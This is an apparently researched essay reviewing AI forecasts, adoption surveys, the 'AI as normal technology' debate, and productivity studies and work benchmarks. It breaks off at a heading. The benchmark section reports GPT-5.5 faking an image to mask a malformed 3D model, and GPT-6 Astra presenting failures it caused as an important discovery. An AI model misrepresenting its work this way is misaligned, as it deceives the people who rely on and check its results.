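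A missing or movable deadline also protects a forecast from being proved wrong. Someone who says that language models will hit a wall can wait for it indefinitely, and someone who expects superintelligence soon can move the date each year. Conditions can protect a forecast too. Since August 2026, the AI 2027 forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is reasonable for forecasts of technology rather than politics. But company heads are calling for a slower pace, so the forecasts should also specify how much slowing would make them void.

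People should set the rules for grading these claims before they know the outcomes. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does part of this for a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It marks three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade, and it states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks for intermediate predictions, which are also useful. A company that expects an enormous change in two years should be able to say what people will see after one. The Redwood essay tries to supply these predictions for Anthropic and gives the company's own prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

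Scoring a forecaster fairly also requires collecting all of their predictions, including the dull ones, and comparing them with a simple trend projection or a rival's forecast from the same time. Kokotajlo asked for such a comparison in 2021, when he challenged critics to produce an equally detailed scenario from the same year. Few could, which is some evidence of his skill but also evidence that most people thought it unwise to try.

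Several predictions from 2025 and 2026 will soon be ready for such a test, and some will be much easier to grade than others.

| Who | Prediction | Date | Difficulty in grading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Nobody has said which disciplines, or how to compare |
| Taylor Lunt, a sceptic | AI will not let developers make a game of 2025 quality in a month | July 2027 | People will disagree about quality |
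| AI 2027 authors | A company would choose AI alone over the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | The company may not say, and may never face the choice |
| Greenblatt | Two-week time horizon | Start of 2028 | Little, if METR can still measure it |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI does a small firm's taxes from start to finish as well as a good manager | 2028 (median) | Little, since anyone with a small firm can try it |

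## What people use AI for, and how fast use spreads

Forecasters have predicted the use of AI less accurately than its capabilities, and even current use is hard to measure. In American surveys since late 2025, estimates of how much of the country uses AI range from 17% to 78%, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count as use.

### How many people and firms use AI

The Real-Time Population Survey, the broadest measure, questions about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. The share who use generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code) for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. Use for work is lower, at 45.2% of employed adults in the same survey in May 2026, and generative AI helped with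 6.3% of all work hours, according to Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026).

The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work. The figures below come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Use of AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
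|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Daily use grew by 60% in a year, while the total number of users grew by only 18%. Much of the recent change probably comes from existing users turning to AI more often, which a count of users does not measure. Daily use also varies widely by industry. It is 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks.

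Firms report much lower rates. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks. The share using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, citing a government working paper, reports that the share was just over 21% for the second quarter as a whole. That was close to what businesses had predicted six months earlier. In 2023, they expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

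### How wording changes the totals

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover any business function, so a shop that uses a chatbot for its accounts would now count. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September, to just under 10%. By the end of December it was about 18%. Most of that jump must come from the new wording, because the share had risen only half as much in the year to September. In manufacturing, where many uses of AI are unrelated to the production line, the new question raised the figure by 159%.

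The highest figure comes from a November 2025 survey of senior executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Their answers imply that 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that had adopted AI. Allen thinks the gap between this and the Census figure of 18% comes mainly from what each survey counts. The Census figure is a share of firms, so a bakery with three staff counts as much as a bank with 100,000. About 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more provide 56% of the jobs, and large firms use AI most.

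Later Census data show that weighting firms by size closes less than a quarter of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% if each firm counts in proportion to its employees. Allen suggests some possible causes for the rest of the gap. Businesses that answer the Census survey may think it covers only substantial use, and executives may feel pressure to report that their companies use AI.

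Surveys of workers disagree less, but their results also depend on the question. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Gallup's figure of 32% covers only people who use AI a few times a week. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports weekly use of 28% from another study in which Gallup took part. Surveys also disagree on whether use at work is rising. Of the three followed in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, one shows it falling and the other two show it approaching 50%.

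The share of work hours spent using AI is more useful for judging near-term change than any of these headcounts, in which someone who asks one question a month can count as much as someone who uses AI all day. But people have to estimate their hours from memory, and an average hides how concentrated the benefits are. In a survey of 38,375 adults in summer 2026, *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of the hours people said AI saved them.

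### What people use it for

AI companies' logs show what people actually typed rather than what they remember typing. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI separates "asking", where someone wants information, from "doing", where they want the system to produce something. People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. Making and analysing images and other media is the fastest-growing use. It accounts for 7.8% of messages, well behind practical advice, writing and looking things up.

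Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classifies conversations with Claude by what they produce. Explanations account for 17%, documents and reports for 15% and guidance for 11%, while code and other technical work make up about a sixth. Personal conversations rise from around 35% on weekdays to just under half at weekends. Recipe requests peak at 6 p.m., and requests for sleep advice peak at about 5 a.m.

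Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's logs represent AI use as a whole, and either dataset alone could mislead readers about how much of that use is coding. *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, published by The Decoder, reports that coding was the most common use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%, but makes up less than 5% of requests in OpenAI's figures. Claude attracts programmers, and OpenAI's data exclude its coding agent, Codex.

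Logs also make it hard to tell which jobs AI is helping with. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft with their own survey, which asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did and which they used AI for. The four sources agreed poorly, with no correlation between any two above 0.4. This seems to be because the software that classifies conversations has access to the text but not the user's job, so it may label a lawyer's request for help with a contract as editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers have occupations that list it as a task.

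Bick and colleagues describe present use as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but no more than 70% of the people who do any given task use AI for it. Use is highest in management, business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services and manual work. Clerical workers use it less than researchers had predicted from the nature of clerical tasks, possibly because of rules on privacy and compliance.

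People who do nearly identical work and have access to the same models differ a great deal in whether they use AI. Experience seems to explain part of this difference. Workers who have used AI for longer use it for more tasks, and those whose jobs include a task that suits AI well are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. If people only have to learn the tools once and can then apply them widely, they should keep finding more uses for AI even if the models stop improving.

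### AI as normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology" (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) is the most influential argument that this deepening will take a long time. They use "normal" to mean that AI will affect society the way earlier general-purpose technologies did, through many decisions by people and institutions. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity as one. They divide the process into four stages. The table follows Narayanan's slides on the essay, which give a measure and limits on speed for each stage.

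| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of whether it helps users | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and risky uses need precautions |
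| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

Most of the limits on the last two stages lie outside the technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century equipment despite its obvious drawbacks. Better equipment exists, but many organisations would have to act together to install it. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the bottleneck is a regulation or another outside constraint. In law and scientific research, competitors may use the time they save against each other. For example, both sides of a lawsuit may file more documents without either side gaining.

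Slow adoption can also slow model development. Narayanan argues that models have learned most of what they can from the internet and must now learn from use. Companies cannot collect that experience until people adopt their products, and people will not adopt them for risky work until they are safe. Self-driving cars took decades to develop partly for this reason.

An example with invented figures shows why the two expect slow effects even from rapid progress. Suppose the four stages take 2, 3, 5 and 10 years, one after another, for a total of 20. If capabilities improve ten times as fast, the first stage shrinks to about two months, but the total falls only to 18.2 years. In reality the stages overlap, but the slowest one still has the most effect on the total. This is why Narayanan says in his slides that AI's transformative effects will arrive "over decades", and why the two tell the AI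 2027 team that 2027 will look much like 2025.

This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. They had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving, so neither a weak model nor an impressive one would be evidence for or against their thesis. Either kind of release is about as likely if the later stages are fast as if they are slow.

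This reasoning holds for a model that only scores higher, but not as a general rule. A model that could learn a company's procedures by itself, or prove reliable enough for a regulator to approve, would directly shorten the later stages, so its release should change estimates of how long they will take. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, saying in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They are also building a system to warn when AI agents cross the thresholds needed for large effects.

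The core claim of the thesis is more modest than its reputation suggests. Its two proponents call it "almost tautological" that a long chain of causes connects AI capabilities to their effects, and most of their opponents would agree. That chain could still play out quickly, so the prediction that the effects will take decades depends on evidence about how fast people and institutions are moving now.

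### Is adoption breaking records?

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a popular chart compares this with the years that Netflix, Facebook and others took. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the chart irrelevant, because social networks are of little use until one's friends join, and Netflix required a subscription. More importantly, opening a website out of curiosity doesn't count as diffusion. A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they take far longer to change how they work.

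Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply after it reached 100 million users, rising to only about 200 million a year later. That slowdown did not last, and the number has now passed a billion. Even a real slowdown in one product might only mean that people are switching to another. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* found that monthly users of Google's Gemini grew by about 30% between August and November, against 5% for ChatGPT. The evidence on user numbers has therefore moved against Narayanan and Kapoor. Their argument about depth of use needs other evidence, and they offer three figures.

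Almost a year after OpenAI released reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. No newer figure measures the same thing, but Anthropic reports that in 2026 users turned on extended thinking, Claude's reasoning mode, in 34% of work conversations linked to the best-paid occupations and 31% of those linked to the worst-paid. These are shares of conversations rather than users, and Claude's users are unusually technical, but the 1% figure is clearly out of date. The guide also notes that GPT-5 dramatically raised the use of reasoning by choosing automatically when to apply it.

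That change supports both sides. Hundreds of millions of people had not used the best models available to them, as one would expect if releasing a model doesn't mean people will adopt it. But the obstacle was a menu for choosing models, which OpenAI removed with one product update. Many people still don't use the strongest models. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line, handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but only 10% of ordinary Claude conversations.

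Their second figure comes from an American Medical Association survey, which found that most doctors used AI, but the total included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two authors consider that use reasonable, because an unreliable system can still help catch errors. The distinction between routine and serious use remains sound, but the 12% describes doctors who had the models of 2024, so it can't show how much doctors rely on AI now.

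The third measure is the share of work hours in which people use generative AI. The original essay noted that 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The latest estimate is 6.3%, about three times the middle of that range, but most of the increase comes from revised methods. The FRED Blog reports that the share was already 4.1% in 2024 on the current series, so it has grown by about half in under two years. The current series also puts the share of adults using AI in the third quarter of 2024 at 44.6%, not 40%.

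A 50% increase over that period is a little under 30% a year, while METR's time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year. The two figures have different units, so they needn't match. But the difference fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, since what models can do has so far increased greatly while the share of the working day that involves them has increased modestly.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption nonetheless feels so fast because a new AI feature reaches everyone at once. People must keep deciding whether to use new features, and they feel pressure even when they decide not to. In the 1990s, by contrast, people heard about the internet years before they could afford a computer, tried it at work or at a friend's house, and then had a slow connection and few websites to visit, so they had time to learn at each step.

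### Replies to the thesis

Scott Alexander wrote the best-known response. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he thinks much depends on recursive self-improvement and was surprised that they hardly mention it. They reply that an AI that improves its own design still cannot remove external obstacles, such as a hospital's liability rules. Alexander also rejects their idea that people are already close to the limit in tasks such as forecasting, because evolution never selected for accurate forecasts. They answer that human ability comes largely from tools and training, and that AI will improve those too.

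The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Alexander asks what superintelligent systems could do, while Narayanan and Kapoor deny that "superintelligence", as usually understood, is a coherent or achievable goal. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, the liability rules may not matter much, because a sufficiently capable system could work around them or persuade people to change them. If they are right, self-improvement will produce better tools that face the same delays in adoption as current ones. We can't settle this disagreement with evidence about adoption by ordinary firms.

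The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts more of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis than its title suggests. It calls them "closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but objects that the slowness comes from institutions, not from AI, and that a change can begin slowly and still be unlike any before it. The essay argues that electricity and computers gave people better tools to think and act with, whereas AI can do the thinking. This is a serious argument about the long run, but it concedes the main point for the years to 2031.

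*AI is Not Normal Technology* also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that turning a general model into a useful product still takes a great deal of hand-written code. It reports that a year after they wrote this, Claude Code was writing about 90% of its own code. That is strong evidence that this second stage has become faster, at least in software, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining effort goes into finding out what customers need.

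The most important reply is that capable agents may remove some of the barriers to their own use, which Claude Code also illustrates. An agent that needs less guidance is easier to learn. Anthropic found that people writing a blog post or article typically go back and forth with Claude 13 times in an ordinary conversation, but typically give Claude Code a single instruction. An agent can also connect old software systems or write the documents that a compliance department requires. If better AI halved the time needed for the last three stages in the arithmetic above as well, the total would fall from 18.2 years to 9.2.

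Anthropic is a good place to look for this effect, because its staff have the best models, strong reasons to use them and few old systems. By August 2026 its AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The barriers to starting had nearly gone, but the limited attention people had for checking results had become a new one. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff had begun building tools to monitor the agents instead.

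Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude. The most valuable uses often required the businesses to reorganise jobs and workplaces, according to *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026). Few American employees report change on that scale. In May 2026, according to Gallup, only 14% of employees at organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done there. In August, 26% of all employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for using AI. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) finds that frequent users spend less time searching for information and writing, but most report no change in how much they collaborate.

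So far, agents seem to shorten the product and early-use stages more than the adaptation stage. AI companies' behavior is consistent with this. OpenAI, for example, sends its own engineers to work inside customers' businesses, including with the tractor maker John Deere and the farmers who use its machines. It would have less reason to do so if its models could help customers adopt them without engineers.

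### Electricity, computers and the internet

The classic study of slow adaptation is "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) by the economic historian Paul David. He wanted to explain why computers had spread through offices without any visible gain in productivity, and he found a precedent in the electric motor. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They didn't reach half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity rose quickly over the next decade.

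A factory in the 1880s had one large steam engine that drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. The first owners to buy electric motors usually replaced only the engine and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. This required new factories and people who knew how to design them, but owners had little reason to tear down old buildings that still worked.

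Later technologies spread faster. About half of American households had a computer by 2000 and internet access by 2001, according to the Census Bureau's household surveys.

| Technology | Counting from | Reached about half | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of factory power | 1882, first power stations | about 1920 | almost 40 years |
| Home computers, share of households | 1981, IBM PC | 2000 | 19 years |
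| Home internet, share of households | 1995, wide commercial access | 2001 | 6 years |
| Generative AI, share of adults aged 18 to 64 | 2022, ChatGPT | spring 2025 | 2½ years |

The rows measure different things. A family had to pay well over a thousand dollars for an early computer, while anyone who already owns a phone can try ChatGPT for free and be counted as a user. The measure for electric motors is the strictest, because it counts how much of the work the motors did.

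Bick, Blandin and Deming made a closer comparison, counting each technology's users from its first mass-market product. They found that by late 2024 generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer, and faster than both the computer and the internet when they included use at home. Narayanan and Kapoor cite figures from this research showing that 40% of adults used generative AI within two years, compared with 20% for computers within three. They object that the comparison ignores price and hours of use, and that on some measures AI may have spread more slowly than the PC did. The difference in price explains why AI spread faster but doesn't change the adoption figures. Accounting for hours of use could reverse the result, but that would require comparable data on how long people used their computers in 1984.

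David measured the share of work, so his figures can be roughly compared with those for AI. AI assisted 6.3% of work hours three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, while the electric motor supplied less than 5% of factory power after about 17 years. The comparison favors AI, because assisting with an hour of work is much less than powering a machine for an hour. Even with a generous allowance for that, AI is spreading through workplaces considerably faster than electricity did. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* of 2025 likewise describes AI as following the pattern of 20th-century technologies on a shorter timescale, though Anthropic has an interest in saying so.

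*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues for comparing AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off within years. The right comparison depends on the effect in question. Smartphones changed how people spent their evenings without any company having to redesign its work, and AI could change habits, friendships and schoolwork just as quickly. Changes to what a bank or a hospital produces will probably come more slowly, more like those from the electric motor, because the organization has to redesign its work. Still, an office can change its procedures faster than a manufacturer can build a factory.

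The share of work hours that AI assists will reach about 13% by the end of 2031 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or about 25% if it keeps growing by the same percentage. The higher figure would mean a big change in office life, but both are far from AI doing most of the work. Reaching that point by 2031 would require much faster growth in use, which would first show up as a sharp rise in the quarterly figures for AI-assisted work hours.

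## Experiments and field studies of AI at work

An hour of work with AI may produce twice as much as an hour without it, or it may produce less. Researchers can't tell which from surveys of use or benchmark scores, so they have to measure the work itself. They have learned the most about programmers, whose tools record every change they make.

### METR's trial and its follow-up

The best-known experiment found that AI slowed experienced software developers down. Between February and June 2025, researchers at METR studied 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers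 had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown finding is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are many generations behind the models of late 2026. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they could believe AI had slowed them down a few months earlier but found it "much much harder to believe now", because newer models needed far less guidance. Even at the time, the result applied to people who knew their software unusually well, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

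The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters because many estimates of AI's benefits rely on self-reports, such as workers' survey answers about hours saved and the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally. METR (2026) ran its own survey in May and warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR asked about speed and value separately, which makes sense because people can become much faster at work that is worth little.

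In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported (METR, 2026) that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

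Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that posts online presented METR's result as an 18% boost to productivity. METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they would not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

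An experiment can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose this developer had one such task and ten two-hour tasks on which AI made no difference. AI would reduce the total time from 40 hours to 22, but an experiment without the long task would find no gain.

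METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but can't say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, gives speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the task and developer, but deliberately uses some assumptions that favour high figures. The follow-up is weak evidence that AI had started to save these developers time by late 2025, and it provides no evidence that the saving was small.

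### Two studies of programmers' output

Researchers can avoid this problem by studying records of ordinary work, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI. The disadvantage is that people choose when and how much to use it.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests, proposed software changes that colleagues normally check before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44.

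AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as they used AI more. The rest of the increase came to all developers at once in early 2026. Better models could have caused it, but so could something unrelated to AI, so AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.1 times its earlier level.

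Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two stricter statistical methods estimated the average effect of adopting AI at only 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet a target for pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise, though a revert rate misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

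The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer collections of code but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been chance. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed people working on mature projects. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are closer to the best case than to the average.

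A pull request must go through further steps before it becomes software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several stages of production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The AI tools they studied span three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

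| What the researchers counted | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers compared each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. Other changes between the two years could distort this comparison, so as a check they also ran it on coding tools that don't use AI.

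They then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of apps failed to find even a modest audience. The data can't show whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to discover them.

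These results quantify Narayanan's observation that companies release software only moderately faster even though AI writes most of their code. But the study omits most software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses. For example, a program that saves an accounts department a day of work each week would not appear in any app store.

### How bottlenecks limit the gain

If AI speeds up only part of a process, the other parts limit how much faster the whole process can get. Suppose a team takes four days to write the code for a new feature and six days to decide what to build, review the code, test it and release it. If AI makes writing the code four times as fast, the total falls from ten days to seven, and the team can release 1.43 times as many features. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, each feature would still take six days.

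In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| What AI speeds up | Days writing code | Days for everything else | Total | Features released, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 time |
| Writing, fourfold | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1.43 times |
| Writing, to no time at all | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.67 times |
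| Writing, fourfold; everything else, twofold | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 times |
| Everything, fourfold | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 times |

The formula reproduces the gap between code and releases on GitHub if writing code is about a quarter of the work behind a release. Making that quarter 17 times as fast raises output by a factor of 1.3. Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model that lets extra code partly make up for a shortage of human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without a matching increase in human work, so 0.25 means that it helps only a little.

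Sceptics can use this arithmetic to explain why impressive tools have modest effects. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) concludes from the GitHub results that AI only makes developers busier. That conclusion is too strong, because the same article reports 20% more releases from one kind of agent, which would be a large gain in most industries.

The arithmetic also supports the argument from trends. Once writing code takes only one day in seven, speeding it up further saves little, but speeding up the other stages saves a lot. In the table, making everything else twice as fast raises the gain from 1.43 to 2.5 times. Output could therefore start to rise much faster even if AI got no better at writing code.

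The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to automate code review, its main bottleneck. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Either AI was doing much of the checking well enough, or the company had lowered its standards and would have problems later. The flat revert rate favours the first explanation, but it is weak evidence about whether the code will be hard to maintain in three years.

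### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Review takes so much effort partly because code can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable. In March 2026, METR published a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix problems in real open-source software and a program tests the result. METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

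The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR scored AI models relative to that rate, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't follow the project's style or were too long, while others failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the software.

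A benchmark score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model can solve 60% of a project's problems unaided. But the models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get feedback and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the models are incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, differed from Claude Opus 4 mainly in writing better code.

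The study does not settle whether maintainers' approval rate is rising more slowly than the benchmark score. It rose by about ten percentage points a year less, but most of that difference disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best at their release. The gap between the two measures is compatible with rapid progress, since both could keep rising.

### Tests built on paid work

Other researchers have built tests from work that people were paid to do, and two of these tests gave opposite impressions in autumn 2025. In September, the best model came close to matching professionals on OpenAI's GDPval. A month later, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI.

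The difference comes largely from the size and kind of the work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index has 240 freelance projects, such as architectural plans, animated advertisements and 3D models, which together represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The average project therefore took a professional about 25 hours and cost nearly $600. An agent succeeds on a project only if human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

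The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Part of the rise may come from better tools, because the newer models could operate more than 30 professional programs and had a second agent to criticise their work. They still fell short on most projects. In one, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see how badly malformed the model was.

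An automatic judge, which the researchers had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models, missed such faults and passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. The researchers also found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer, so a time horizon would poorly summarize the models' ability at this work.

Sceptics emphasise the index's low level. The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* took the original result to mean that AI fails at 97% of remote work. Those who expect rapid change emphasise how fast the index has risen. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) reports the more than sixfold rise since October as a significant improvement and asks what it means for the economy. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the human judges worked for the test's makers.

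Both readings omit the cost of trying AI. The researchers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on a project. If a client spends that much on each attempt and pays a professional $600 whenever it fails, trying AI first saves money only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. At a 15.8% success rate, the client would lose money, even without counting the time spent checking the result. A modestly higher success rate or a cheaper model could make it worthwhile to try AI first on every project, although most attempts would still fail.

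Staff at Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from their own jobs, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that an employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). None of the work was good enough to use without changes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

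Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt and staff now partly automate it. Dropping such tasks keeps the test useful for comparing models, but the average then leaves out work that AI already does.

The choice of tasks affects all these scores. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scores 75.5% on investment banking, law and consulting tasks that take people several hours. For *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis chose especially demanding work in fields such as chip design and biology, and the best model scored 12% in early November 2026.

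| Test | Work it contains | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | Close to matching professionals | September 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 15.8% of projects acceptable | July 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Tasks in banking, law and consulting | 75.5% | 2026 |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | 11 tasks from its own work | 65% of requirements met | October 2026 |
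| GDPx | Tasks in 11 high-value fields | 12% | November 2026 |

Even a perfect score on some of these tests would not mean that AI could replace the people who normally do the work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect AI that scores higher to be more useful, but the tasks in all three benchmarks are well defined and largely self-contained, unlike most jobs.

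### How quickly findings expire

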